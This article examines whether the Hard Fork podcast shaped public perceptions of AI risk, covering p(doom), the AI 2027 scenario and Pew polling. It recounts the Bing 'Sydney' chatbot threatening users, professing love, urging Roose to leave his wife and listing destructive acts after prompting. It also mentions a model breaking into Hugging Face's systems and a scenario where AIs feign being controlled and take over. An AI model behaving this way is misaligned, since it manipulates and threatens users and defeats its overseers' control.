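# Hard Fork's influence on mainstream perceptions of AI risk

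## The show, its turn to AI and its audience

*Hard Fork* was a weekly technology podcast from The New York Times. Kevin Roose, then a technology columnist at the paper, and Casey Newton, who founded the newsletter Platformer, hosted it from October 2022 until September 2026. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few weeks after the first episode, and artificial intelligence soon became the show's main subject. For most of the next four years, the hosts talked to a general audience about ideas that had until then circulated mostly among AI safety researchers and the bloggers around them.

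It is hard to establish whether *Hard Fork* changed what people think about the risks of AI. The number of people who heard or saw the show is only part of the answer, and even that number is difficult to determine.

### Alignment, p(doom) and AGI timelines

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers and users intend, and an alignment failure occurs when the system acts against those intentions. Some failures are fairly mild. In 2025 an update made ChatGPT flatter its users far more than OpenAI had intended, and The New York Times released a *Hard Fork* episode on "The Dangers of A.I. Flattery". Safety researchers most fear that a very capable system will pursue its own goals and take control away from people. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts about how things might go wrong. Many held the traditional view that takeover by misaligned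 AI is the main threat, but the interviewer met more opposition to that view than expected, so the field is less united than it can look from outside.

A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The "p" is mathematical notation for probability, which makes the number look more like a measurement than it is. Two people who both answer "10 percent" may be thinking of different catastrophes or different time periods.

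AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Timelines matter to people who worry about alignment because a short one leaves less time to solve it. Someone can expect AGI soon and have a low p(doom) if they think alignment is easy.

None of this was new in 2022. People had argued about it for years on LessWrong, a community blog started by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he worked. StationLM's *The AI Doomers* (2025), a summary of another podcast's episode, traces the movement back to the Extropians, technological optimists of the 1980s, and describes Yudkowsky as a former optimist who changed sides. Staff at AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind used the same vocabulary. Some of these ideas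 had already reached the general public, notably through Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but an ordinary reader of technology news could easily have missed them.

### From crypto to AI

Newton (2026) recalled in *What was Hard Fork?* that he and Roose pitched the show in 2021, at the height of enthusiasm for cryptocurrency. They assumed they would cover the effort to rebuild the internet on the blockchain, the shared ledger that cryptocurrencies run on, and did not set out to make a show about AI. In *Leaving The Times*, a farewell post from June 2026, Roose described the initial idea as a three-host roundtable on Web 3.0 (the name for that rebuilt internet), meme stocks and the metaverse. The original title was "Not Gonna Make It", after a taunt that crypto enthusiasts used on Twitter against people who had not invested.

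The Times turned it down. Then Kara Swisher, a well-known technology journalist, left her own Times podcast, and the paper gave its feed to Roose and Newton. A feed is the channel through which podcast apps deliver new episodes to subscribers, so the new show started with Swisher's audience. According to Roose, most of the early reviews were from her listeners, who wanted to know how to get the new hosts out of her feed. The hosts' original title was already taken, so they chose another crypto term. A hard fork is a change to a blockchain's rules that can split it into two incompatible versions.

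The first episode came out on 7 October 2022. The New York Times's launch announcement, which ran in Editor & Publisher as *Introducing 'Hard Fork,' a new podcast from The New York Times*, gave three sample questions for the show, and the only one about AI concerned AI-generated art. The other two were about the metaverse and the future of social media.

The news of the next two months suited the hosts well. Elon Musk bought Twitter, and Newton broke a series of stories about it. The crypto exchange FTX collapsed, which gave them an early episode and discredited the premise of their pitch. Then ChatGPT came out. Roose had already written a book about AI and automation and had sources in the industry.

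The hosts then gave far more of the show to AI than to any other subject. Roose exaggerates slightly when he says they decided "to focus pretty much exclusively on AI". Newton called AI the show's "organizing principle" but added that they made room for other stories, and the 2026 episodes in StationLM's *Hard Fork* listing include discussions of prediction markets, Tim Cook's legacy at Apple and whether social media bans for teenagers work. The hosts regularly had executives from AI labs on the show and, according to Newton, asked them from the beginning how they planned to build their systems safely. They also interviewed academic researchers, teachers, students and doctors, tried out early companion chatbots and spent an afternoon in Google's robot lab. In February 2023 Roose had the conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot that Newton credits with taking AI safety into the mainstream.

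Newton also wrote that "the more we talked about AI, the more people listened." That may well be true, but public interest in AI was rising over the same months, so the hosts may have benefited from that interest rather than created it.

The format stayed loose. A typical episode ran a little over an hour and combined talk about the week's news with an interview, and often a recurring comic segment such as the Hot Mess Express, in which the hosts rated the week's craziest technology headlines. The hosts liked to think aloud. In an interview with Longform, a podcast about writers, Newton said that people "like to be a little bit confused" and enjoy hearing others talk through things they do not quite understand. Roose said that print feels definitive, whereas on a podcast he could admit he did not know what to make of something and ask listeners to check back in a month. Thinking aloud suits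 discussion of AGI timelines and p(doom), where forecasts keep changing and nobody can yet check them.

### What the Times supplied and what Newton brought

Roose and Newton hosted the show with the support of a large organization. Besides the podcast feed, the Times supplied a studio in its San Francisco bureau, producers, designers, a theme composer and advertising sales staff. Paula Szuchman, who ran the audio department, got up before dawn for the first several months to edit each episode. Newton described one producer, Rachel Cohn, as a voice for the audience who caught ideas that might bore or confuse listeners. A show that explains AI alignment to a general audience needs someone in that role. Times reporters came on to discuss their stories, and the paper's events team helped stage the live shows.

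The Times could also give the show a great deal of publicity. It announced the launch on the feed of *Rabbit Hole*, Roose's 2020 audio series about internet radicalization, in an item titled *Kevin Has a New Podcast* (2022). *Rabbit Hole* had briefly topped the podcast charts. A critic at Podcast Review joked about the number of press releases that accompanied the launch and attributed them to the paper's marketing power. The Times was still investing in the show in January 2026. *NY Times hires editor for tech news show "Hard Fork"* (Roush, 2026) reproduced a memo from that month in which the paper announced that Vjeran Pavic, a video producer from The Verge, would lead the show into a "video-first era".

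The New York Times' subscription model limited *Hard Fork*'s reach by restricting access to past episodes. New episodes went out free, but by August 2026 the show's Apple Podcasts page marked that month's episodes as subscriber-only and directed listeners to the newspaper's app for past ones. A newcomer who wanted to hear what the hosts had thought of ChatGPT in 2022 would probably have had to pay.

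Newton had never worked at the Times. He had reported for The Verge for years, had a background in improv comedy, and in 2020 had founded the newsletter Platformer, which he kept running alongside the podcast. Newton says on his website that the newsletter has "more than 200,000 weekly readers", and some of them presumably followed him to the show. He has since gained a personal connection to the industry through his fiancé, who works at Anthropic, and he discloses the relationship at the top of his columns about AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was twice a guest on the show.

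### How many people listened

No public download or listener figure for *Hard Fork* alone has turned up, nor has a reliable count of its YouTube subscribers. The Times must have had a download or listener figure, since Podnews, a podcast trade publication, names Podtrac and three other services that counted the show's downloads or listeners for it.

The nearest published figure for Hard Fork's audience is the Times's download total for all its audio. The Times reported an average of 110 million downloads a month in 2023, according to *'Not a podcast app'* (Maher, 2024). That total covers some 2,300 recordings released that year, including episodes of *The Daily*, the most popular news podcast in the United States. A weekly show would account for about fifty of those recordings, and there is no sensible way to work out its share of the downloads.

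Chart positions are the best available evidence of the show's audience, because they at least reflect what listeners did. According to tracking data for 27 July 2025, *Hard Fork* ranked third among technology podcasts on Apple's American chart, fourth on its British and Canadian charts, and eighth on Spotify's American technology chart. These high rankings show an audience well beyond the United States. But they don't show how many people listened, they cover only technology podcasts, and they can change quickly, as in Germany, where the show rose from tenth to sixth in a day.

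The other evidence is a weaker guide to audience size. *Hard Fork* appears in TIME's July 2025 list, *The 100 Best Podcasts of All Time*, with the tagline "Making sense of AI and beyond". The magazine's editors chose the podcasts and listed them alphabetically, so the show has no rank. Eliana Dockterman, who led the project, weighed influence, longevity and storytelling quality, according to Barrett Media's report on the six sports podcasts that made the list. The show's selection is some evidence of its influence, but it reflects the editors' judgment of podcasts rather than data about listeners.

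Both live shows, in San Francisco in June 2025 and June 2026, sold out. This shows that the show had fans keen enough to buy tickets in the city where the AI industry is concentrated, and not much else. (The second featured Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft. Roush (2026), in *Roose, Newton sign with talent agency*, quotes a Variety report that puts the event in April, but on 29 May the team was still preparing for it, according to the episode notes in Podfriend's *Hard Fork* listing.)

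Hard Fork has released roughly 200 episodes. Play Podcasts gives a median length of 67 minutes, which implies more than 200 hours of audio, although the episode count includes some reruns of other Times podcasts. A regular listener would have spent far longer with Roose and Newton than most people ever spend reading about AI risk, but there is no figure for how many regular listeners the show had.

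In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that companies were offering the hosts seven-figure sums for their next show, possibly as much as $5 million a year, according to Roush (2026) in *Roose, Newton show could garner seven figures annually*. The bidders presumably believed that a large audience would follow the hosts. The kind of audience also mattered, because technology companies had become some of the biggest podcast advertisers and wanted to reach early adopters.

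There is little evidence of who listened to the show beyond the hosts' own impressions. In a farewell post, Roose wrote that he had heard from chief executives in Silicon Valley, botanists in Scotland and schoolteachers in Oregon, from 11-year-olds who listened with their parents and from 80-year-olds who wanted something to discuss with their grandchildren. He saw no pattern except that they were interested in AI, afraid of it, or looking for something light-hearted for the Friday commute. People who write to a podcast are not a representative sample of its audience, and Roose may have chosen the more charming examples for his farewell, but his account is still decent evidence that the show reached people outside the technology industry.

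No evidence has turned up that policymakers or rank-and-file employees of AI labs listened to the show. Some of the chief executives Roose mentions may have run labs, though he does not say so. The heads of several labs appeared as guests, so they evidently thought the audience worth addressing, but this does not show that they listened themselves.

### The hosts' departure and *Machine Gods*

Roose announced in June 2026 that he was leaving the Times to start a company with Newton because they wanted to own what they made. He said the last *Hard Fork* episode would come in August. The hosts retired their recurring segments that month, with the final Hot Mess Express on 7 August and the final HatGPT on 28 August, but the last episode came out on 18 September, according to the Times' episode list. The hosts spent part of it on why everyone was suddenly talking about AI safety and the rest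 on listeners' questions.

The Times kept the *Hard Fork* name. On 1 October it introduced Max Read, who writes a newsletter about technology and the internet, as guest host "for the next few months", with a changing panel of Times reporters. Roose and Newton had once invited Read onto the show as one of several critics of their AI coverage. *The Times' Talent Trap* (Korach, 2026) lists the pair among several video and podcast stars who left the paper within a few months, while its leaders were trying to build a video business.

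Roose and Newton make the new show, *Machine Gods*, through a company they own equally. NPR, the American public radio network, distributes it and sells the advertising. NPR (2026) announced the deal on 16 September, promising two episodes a week from October and a radio version for its member stations in early 2027. The hosts call their approach "AI realism", meaning that they take AI's progress and risks seriously without assuming either disaster or utopia. The show had launched by 22 October, and for the second episode they interviewed two safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, according to *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026).

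Radio was one reason Roose and Newton picked NPR over other partners. Newton told Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *Kevin Roose and Casey Newton partner with NPR for new AI show*, that radio reaches people who are "plugged into" policy and lawmaking in Washington, and that this mattered a lot at such an important moment for AI regulation. He was describing NPR's audience, not *Hard Fork*'s. If anything, the remark suggests he thought *Hard Fork* still had listeners to win in Washington.

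## The Bing chatbot conversation of February 2023

Newton wrote that Roose's conversation with Microsoft's chatbot "captivated the world and brought AI safety discussions into the mainstream". He was writing a farewell to the show, where one would expect some generosity. But his claim is easier to check than most about the show's influence, because many people wrote about the chatbot that week, Roose published the full transcript, and Pew Research Center asked Americans how they felt about AI before and after the conversation.

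### What Roose asked and how the chatbot answered

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft opened a new version of its Bing search engine, which included a chatbot that ran on an OpenAI model, to a wider group of testers. Roose was so impressed at first that he declared he was making Bing his default search engine, as the Next Big Idea Club recalled a month later. Then he started seeing screenshots from people who had pushed the chatbot into odd behaviour. He tested its limits himself on the night of Valentine's Day, he told The Ringer (2023), in a conversation that lasted about two hours and 10,000 words.

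*Toward Cultural Interpretability* (Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan, 2024) describes the transcript as a drama in two acts. In the first, Roose tried to get the chatbot to reveal secrets. When it refused to give its internal code name, he asked whether the name was Sydney, and it replied, "How did you know that?" He then asked how it felt about its rules and what ability it wished it had. According to *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (Roine, Refsum and Rettberg, 2026), a close reading of several long chatbot conversations, the chatbot dropped its formal style for an emotional, almost childlike one after four questions of this kind.

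Roose next brought up Carl Jung's idea of the shadow self, the part of a person that holds the desires they hide. The chatbot replied that it did not know whether it had one. He asked it to imagine one anyway, and its answer included "I want to be free" and "I want to be alive". When he asked what its shadow self might do, it started listing destructive acts such as hacking into computers and spreading misinformation before a safety filter deleted the list. He asked again as a hypothetical and got a fuller answer. He kept pushing until it mentioned stealing nuclear codes, which the filter also deleted. The chatbot then accused him of being manipulative and asked to end the conversation. Roose apologized for not being a "better friend" and offered to change the subject.

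Roose asked the chatbot who had trained it. It named Alice, Bob and Carol, which are stock names in textbook examples, and Roose asked for their surnames. He suggested that its makers were probably scared it would become too powerful and betray them, and it agreed. Then it asked whether he trusted and liked it. He wrote "i trust you and i like you!" and it replied, "I'm Sydney, and I'm in love with you!"

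The chatbot then urged Roose to leave his wife. He had not asked for any of this, and he tried to change the subject to movies and programming languages. When he eventually asked for help buying a rake, the chatbot answered as a search engine would. But it later returned to the subject of love, and he gave up and closed the chat.

### The column, the podcast and Microsoft's limits

The Times published Roose's column and the transcript on Thursday 16 February. It also put the story on its front page, according to Fortune (2023). Roose called the conversation his strangest experience with any technology and said he had trouble sleeping afterwards.

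Roose also went on *The Daily* twice that week. "Something is not right," he told listeners in the episode about the conversation. The *Hard Fork* hosts then discussed on their own show why Bing seemed more powerful and more unsettling than they had first believed, and *The Daily* ran that whole episode in its feed, according to the *Hard Fork* show notes. Since *The Daily* is far more popular, a good share of the people who heard the episode probably heard it there.

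The podcast made its more distinctive contribution a week later, in *Kevin Killed Sydney + Reddit's C.E.O. Defends Section 230* (2023), with a discussion that a front-page story about a chatbot professing love has little room for. By then the hosts held that Bing was not sentient but was "more than glorified autocomplete", and they discussed how people should talk about such systems.

Microsoft had started to respond before the column appeared. *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the product's first week, went up on Wednesday night, according to GeekWire. In it the company explained that in sessions of 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into answers that did not fit "our designed tone". Within days Microsoft capped chats at 50 turns per day and five per session, counting one question and one reply as a turn. The session limit would have ended Roose's conversation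 before he brought up Jung. Microsoft gave a similar reason for the caps, that very long sessions can confuse the model, and added that only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages.

It is unclear whether Roose's conversation with Sydney led Microsoft to cap Bing chats. He had taken the conversation to Microsoft before publication, so the company may already have had it in mind on Wednesday night. But Microsoft credited feedback from users in general when it announced the caps, and many other people were also embarrassing the company that week.

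### What people had already posted

The day before the column, the software developer Simon Willison published a round-up of Bing's behaviour (Willison, 2023, *Bing*). In one exchange it included, a user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. The chatbot insisted that the year was 2022, so the film was not out yet, and told the user to apologize or start again "with a better attitude". When another user told it that it could not remember past conversations, it gave a long, despairing reply. Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published the chatbot's confidential instructions, asked what it thought of him. It called him a potential threat and said it would not harm him "unless you harm me first". Willison later reported that the round-up drew more than a million visitors and got him onto live television news (Willison, 2023, *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing*).

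The code name, the secret rules and the threats were all public before the Times published anything. Sydney had also already produced an alter ego similar to the shadow self. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, had asked it to imagine an AI that was its opposite, and it came up with one called Venom. He called the conversation "the most surprising and mind-blowing computer experience of my life".

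Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI safety closely, reviewed Roose's transcript that week in *AI #1*. He found the opening "all standard stuff" by then and thought the new material began with the shadow self. He accused Roose of manipulating his source, but judged that the Times had done better than The Associated Press, whose reporter Bing had compared to Hitler, because the Times published its full transcript while the AP only described one. Mike Solana attacked the column at length in Pirate Wires, but he also wrote that the Times transcript looked authentic and complete, whereas most of the popular screenshots were cropped or impossible to verify.

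Others had already discovered the problem, but the Times added a complete record, a much broader readership and a story that was easy to retell.

### Alignment failure or familiar script

Safety researchers had also judged the chatbot misaligned by 15 February. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety, posted a collection of examples on LessWrong titled *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*. He was surprised at how badly Microsoft and OpenAI seemed to have done the fine-tuning, the extra training that turns a raw language model into a well-behaved assistant. The failures looked worse to him than ChatGPT's, and some looked new. He was scared that Bing might run on a larger model and that failures of this kind might become harder to remove as models grow.

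The chatbot's behavior fits the definition of an alignment failure rather well, because it departed from what Microsoft wanted. Under its leaked instructions, the chatbot was supposed to avoid controversial answers, keep the name Sydney secret and refuse to discuss its rules, but it did none of this reliably. By complaining about the chatbot's tone, Microsoft conceded that the product had behaved in ways the company had not intended. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought "tone" was a disingenuous word for the problem and blamed Microsoft for removing guardrails that had worked in ChatGPT.

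The rival reading starts from how a language model produces text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word based on the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. That text includes whatever the user types. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, cite Roose's conversation and argue that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character, which can change in response to the conversation. The novels and screenplays in the training data contain many rejected lovers and AI systems that turn on humans, and a model will play either with suitable prompting. On this view, the model has no "true authentic voice", so Roose could not have exposed a hidden Sydney.

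Roine and colleagues found a good deal in the transcript to support this. Roose addressed the chatbot as a person nearly throughout, and he supplied the idea of a machine that betrays its makers. His question about whether the trainers' names were real prompted a new storyline about people hiding their identities. And the one time he asked for something from a search engine, he got a search engine. Solana put the point more rudely: "Kevin is making scary faces in a mirror, and talking to himself." (Solana's account of the mechanism is shakier. He has Bing searching the web for scary stories at each step, which a model trained on so many of them would hardly need to do.)

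The role-play account is probably right about the cause, but that does not mean Roose's prompts were the whole problem. The person who wanted to see *Avatar* had not given the chatbot a story about a hostile machine, and Roose spent the last third of his conversation trying to steer it away from the love story. A chatbot that adopts a menacing character so easily, and keeps it when the user objects, is not working as its makers intended, whatever the reason.

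The two readings differ most over what to expect next. If Sydney was only a badly chosen role, better fine-tuning should fix it. In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, leaned towards this view. He guessed that Bing was "acting out a kind of story" rather than pursuing goals of its own, thought the fix might be straightforward and saw no risk of catastrophe from this chatbot. But he was disturbed that nobody could explain its behaviour with confidence while companies were racing to build stronger systems in the same way. He added that an easy fix might give false reassurance. Shanahan and colleagues similarly concede that once a chatbot can send email or use other tools, the difference between acting for itself and playing a character that does so "starts to look a little moot".

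### How far the story travelled

Fortune had picked up the conversation by 17 February, and by the time Solana wrote, Roose's tweet about it had appeared on people's screens 4.2 million times. The conversation also drew attention outside technology news. John Oliver apparently covered it on his television programme, judging by the episode notes of Probably Science (2023), on which Roose discussed the comedian's "backhanded compliments". The novelist Mary Gaitskill wrote in the online magazine UnHerd that she had seen no reason why anyone would want to talk to a chatbot until she came across the transcript. There is little evidence of attention from government. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, alluded to "Kevin's experience", but she did so as a guest on *Hard Fork*.

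Academics have kept returning to the conversation. Jones and colleagues used the transcript to study politeness between people and machines, and noted that Roose ignored most of the questions Sydney asked about him. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), a research post on monitoring a model's character traits, opens with Sydney as an example of a personality gone wrong.

The publicity also seems to have affected later chatbots, because newer models train on internet text that includes a lot of writing about Sydney. Readers sent Roose screenshots of chatbots that were oddly hostile to him, including some with no connection to Bing, and one answer ended "I hate Kevin Roose", according to *AI Gossip* (2025). *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) describes a systematic way to study this, in which 12 models wrote 4,536 fairy tales for children. The models wrote some tales in their default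 persona, some under Microsoft's original leaked instructions, and some under a prompt that told them only that they were Sydney, so that they had to rely on what they had picked up about Sydney in training.

Nearly all of this attention went to the column and the transcript. Roose used the attention to promote the podcast, as Solana complained, so in February 2023 the Times was probably bringing listeners to *Hard Fork* rather than the reverse. Newton's claim is therefore about something his co-host wrote for the Times, and the show deserves only part of the credit.

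There is also some doubt about what the public took from the story. According to the Next Big Idea Club, the transcript "left many wondering" whether Sydney was sentient. That is a separate question from whether Microsoft could make its product do what it intended, since a system can be badly misaligned without feeling anything. A reader could have followed the story without encountering the word "alignment".

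### Opinion before and after

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. These are the results, in percentages of US adults.

| Year | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
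| 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Concern rose by 14 points between the 2022 and 2023 waves and has hardly moved since. The small changes after 2023 could easily be noise, since the latest wave, which surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026, had a margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center 2026, topline).

The jump is consistent with Newton's claim, but other events between the two Pew surveys could also explain it. Pew did the 2022 survey in December and the next one around the start of August 2023. Between them, besides the Bing conversation, ChatGPT was spreading faster than nearly any consumer product before it. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. At the start of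 May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, announced that he had left Google and wanted to speak freely about the dangers. At the end of that month hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

No survey separates the effects of these events. The letter, Hinton's departure and the extinction statement were probably more directly about AI safety than a chatbot's declaration of love, and ChatGPT probably affected far more people. Pew's question is also broad. Someone who fears losing their job counts as concerned just as much as someone who fears extinction, and Pew reports that worry about job losses has been rising.

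Unlike polls, experiments can isolate the effect of news coverage. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments in which a total of 10,800 participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms to society or stressed its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms, which remained the greater worry. This makes it plausible that a front-page story could shift some readers' poll answers. But reading headlines in a survey is very different from living through the news of 2023, and nobody has run a comparable experiment with episodes of *Hard Fork*.

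After 2023, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI stayed within two points of where it had been. Most of Hard Fork's run falls in those years, and the show covered AI nearly every week, so it is hard to argue that the podcast greatly changed how concerned the public was. It may still have taught its listeners a great deal about what to be concerned about, which Pew's question could not measure.

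Newton's claim therefore seems about half right. The conversation gave the public a famous example of an AI system misbehaving, and researchers still use it. It is much harder to believe that the conversation alone brought safety discussions into the mainstream, given the events of the next four months.

### The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an experimental model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous Agents* describes this as "the first wake-up call about the perils of AI" for many Americans. If that is right, the Sydney conversation of February 2023 had not alerted much of the public to those perils.

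The two cases reached the public in very different ways. In 2023, a chatbot's words became news because a journalist published a transcript of his conversation with it and the story made the front page. Critics could reasonably object that he had prompted the chatbot to say what it did, and Sydney had only talked about hacking. In 2026, the model had acted against another company, and OpenAI itself announced the incident. *Hard Fork*, then in its last months, was one of many outlets covering the story, which did not depend on a host drawing it out. State and federal lawmakers from both parties called for investigations and legal action, a response with no obvious parallel in February 2023.

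In September a Quinnipiac poll found that 86 percent of respondents wanted AI companies to abide by independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Quinnipiac's question is much closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers than Pew's. The result cannot isolate the break-in's effect, because there is no earlier result to compare it with and an Anthropic researcher's public resignation over the risk of extinction was also in the news that month. Pew's latest interviews ended on 28 June, just before the disclosure.

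## Probabilities of doom and forecasts of AGI

In November 2023 Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was a guest on *Hard Fork*. When the hosts raised existential risk from AI, she said she was grateful that it was not her job and turned to fraud, discrimination and privacy, which were part of her job. Yet a public online list of p(doom) estimates, maintained by volunteers, now gives hers as about 15 percent, with no date or explanation.

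The number most likely came from the hosts' own questioning. Roose was interested in p(doom) at the time, and in December the Times published his column about it, "Silicon Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric".

Four of the list's 39 entries, about a tenth, involve the show or its hosts. Newton (5 percent) and Roose (5 to 15 percent) have their own entries, among Turing Award winners and the heads of AI labs. The entry for Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, cites a *Hard Fork* episode from February 2024, and the fourth entry is Khan's. The article around the list relies more heavily on Roose, citing his column six times, including for the term's apparent origin in a 2009 comment on LessWrong and for the main objections to it. As with the Bing conversation, Roose's writing for the paper seems to have spread further than the podcast.

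A listener who adopted Newton's or Roose's number would have ended up close to a typical AI researcher's estimate. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 14.4 percent. But the survey asked about extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, within 100 years, and the hosts' entries on the list specify neither an outcome nor a period.

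### What the number leaves out

Critics object that a p(doom) given alone leaves out the outcome, the time period and the conditions it assumes, and the list has examples of each omission. Paul Christiano, who used to lead research at the US AI Safety Institute, is listed at 50 percent, his estimate of the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. His estimate for extinction alone was about 20 percent. Geoffrey Hinton gave 10 to 20 percent after taking other people's opinions into account, but more than 50 percent on his own judgment.

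Karnofsky's entry, "10–90%", is stranger because it comes from a complaint about other people's overconfidence. He said he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10 percent or above 90 percent, assuming very powerful AI arrived soon. The list presents that range as his own forecast.

Conditions matter because a p(doom) usually combines two guesses. If all the danger comes from AGI, then

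p(doom) = p(AGI arrives) × p(doom if AGI arrives).

Someone who thinks AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving, and a 40 percent chance of causing catastrophe if it does, has a p(doom) of 20 percent. So does someone who puts those chances at 80 and 25 percent. The first person has more reason to work on making AGI safe or on stopping it, while the second mostly needs to prepare for its arrival. A listener who hears only "20 percent" from both would miss this difference and think they agreed.

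In Khan's case, the context was more informative than the number. Listeners learned that a leading American regulator did not consider extinction risk part of her job. Someone who saw only the 15 percent figure could conclude that she believed there was about a one-in-seven chance of catastrophe and kept policing scams anyway. The figure may accurately record what she thought, but readers can't tell from the list which outcome she considered 15 percent likely.

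### AI 2027

By the spring of 2025 the show was paying more attention to when AGI would arrive. In March Roose had argued in his column that powerful AI was near and that most people underestimated it. In early April he wrote about *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a Berkeley non-profit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before and accused it of recklessness. Kokotajlo returned to the show on 11 April, in the episode *Big Tech's Tariff Chaos + A.I. 2027 + Llama Drama* (2025).

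Roose told listeners that the scenario was science fiction, though he thought it rested on testable predictions. It starts with an AI lab building AI that can do all the work of its best programmers. These systems still lack "research taste" (judgment about which experiments to run) and cannot yet cooperate in groups of thousands. About six months later, new training has given them both abilities, and they can do AI research without people. Algorithms then improve about 25 times as fast as before, although the supply of computing power grows no faster. By the end of 2027, the systems are vastly better than humans.

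The story has two endings. In one, the developers slow down for a few months and solve alignment. In the other, they keep racing, and AI systems that only pretended to be under control take over. Kokotajlo's team wrote the second ending first because they considered it the most likely.

His forecasts were more cautious than the title suggests. When the hosts asked what was "very likely" to happen in the next couple of years, he replied, "Well, I wouldn't say very likely." He gave a 50 percent chance of fully autonomous superhuman coders by the end of 2027. He said the remaining steps after that could easily take five years instead of one, or only two months. He still thought superintelligence would probably arrive by the end of the decade.

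The hosts put some good objections to Kokotajlo. One prominent researcher had taken the scenario for an April Fool's joke. David Autor, an economist at MIT, had told Roose by email that language models are a superpowered version of one part of human cognition and other parts are still missing. "I just don't believe that swimming faster and faster allows you to fly," he wrote. Kokotajlo agreed, but replied that the scenario includes several further breakthroughs between the superhuman coder and superintelligence, which come quickly because AI is doing the research. They therefore disagree about how much automated coders would speed up the search for whatever is missing. Kokotajlo said his team's figures came from back-of-the-envelope calculations and short essays.

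Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, had objected that a vivid story about a race to superintelligence could help cause such a race. Kokotajlo said he was "quite worried about that as well". He pointed out that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had credited Yudkowsky's warnings with speeding up AGI. But he would rather tell everyone than rely on backroom negotiations, and he hoped that enough people would react well. Huang's worry also applies to a popular podcast, perhaps more than to a website that mostly AI researchers read.

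Kokotajlo's later statements changed his forecast less than they may appear to. In September 2025 he told Luisa Rodriguez of the 80,000 Hours Podcast that AGI could arrive by 2029. That is two years after 2027, but AGI is a later milestone than a superhuman coder, and the date fits what he had told *Hard Fork* about the end of the decade. In July 2026 he discussed his team's follow-up, *AI 2040: Plan A*, on the 80,000 Hours Podcast. As Rodriguez and Cox explain, the plan is a proposal that includes a deal between the United States and China to slow AI development. The 2040 in its title is not his new forecast. A *Hard Fork* listener who remembered "2027" but forgot the coin flip would have lost the same sort of information as a reader who finds Khan listed at 15 percent.

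Other Times listeners heard about the scenario five weeks after the *Hard Fork* episode, when the columnist Ross Douthat (2025) interviewed Kokotajlo on his own podcast in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Roose's coverage may have helped prompt the interview, but AI and policy circles were already discussing the scenario.

### AI as a "normal" technology

The hosts said listeners had been asking for weeks, if not months, for a guest who did not expect AI to have transformed society by 2028. A week after Kokotajlo's appearance, they brought on such a guest, Arvind Narayanan, in *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a ‘Normal’ Technology? + HatGPT*. He presented an essay he had written with Sayash Kapoor that compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took years or decades to spread through the economy.

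Narayanan accepted that AI was improving rapidly and could speed up its own development, but he disagreed with Kokotajlo about the consequences. A system's power depends on what people allow it to do as well as on its capability, and he thought people could refuse to hand over control. He argued that companies would have commercial reasons to refuse, because unsafe deployments would lose them money and damage their reputations, much as car makers eventually had to compete on safety. Governments could help with simple rules, such as a ban on AI owning wealth.

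He was therefore unimpressed by alignment research as a defence against superintelligence. He said "you've already lost" if AI systems become so powerful that everything depends on their alignment.

Roose objected that AI seemed to be spreading very fast, since around 40 percent of American adults already used generative AI. Narayanan replied that the figure counted someone who wrote a limerick once a week as a user. Use came to about an hour per working week, and by that measure, he said, AI was spreading no faster than personal computers had.

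The hosts challenged Narayanan more effectively on incentives. Roose cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI was giving its safety testers less time because of competition, and Newton asked why the essay left out the military, where arms races usually start. Narayanan said he was not confident that companies would behave well, and that getting them to do so would take constant work from society. He also conceded that the military could be the "Achilles heel" of the argument.

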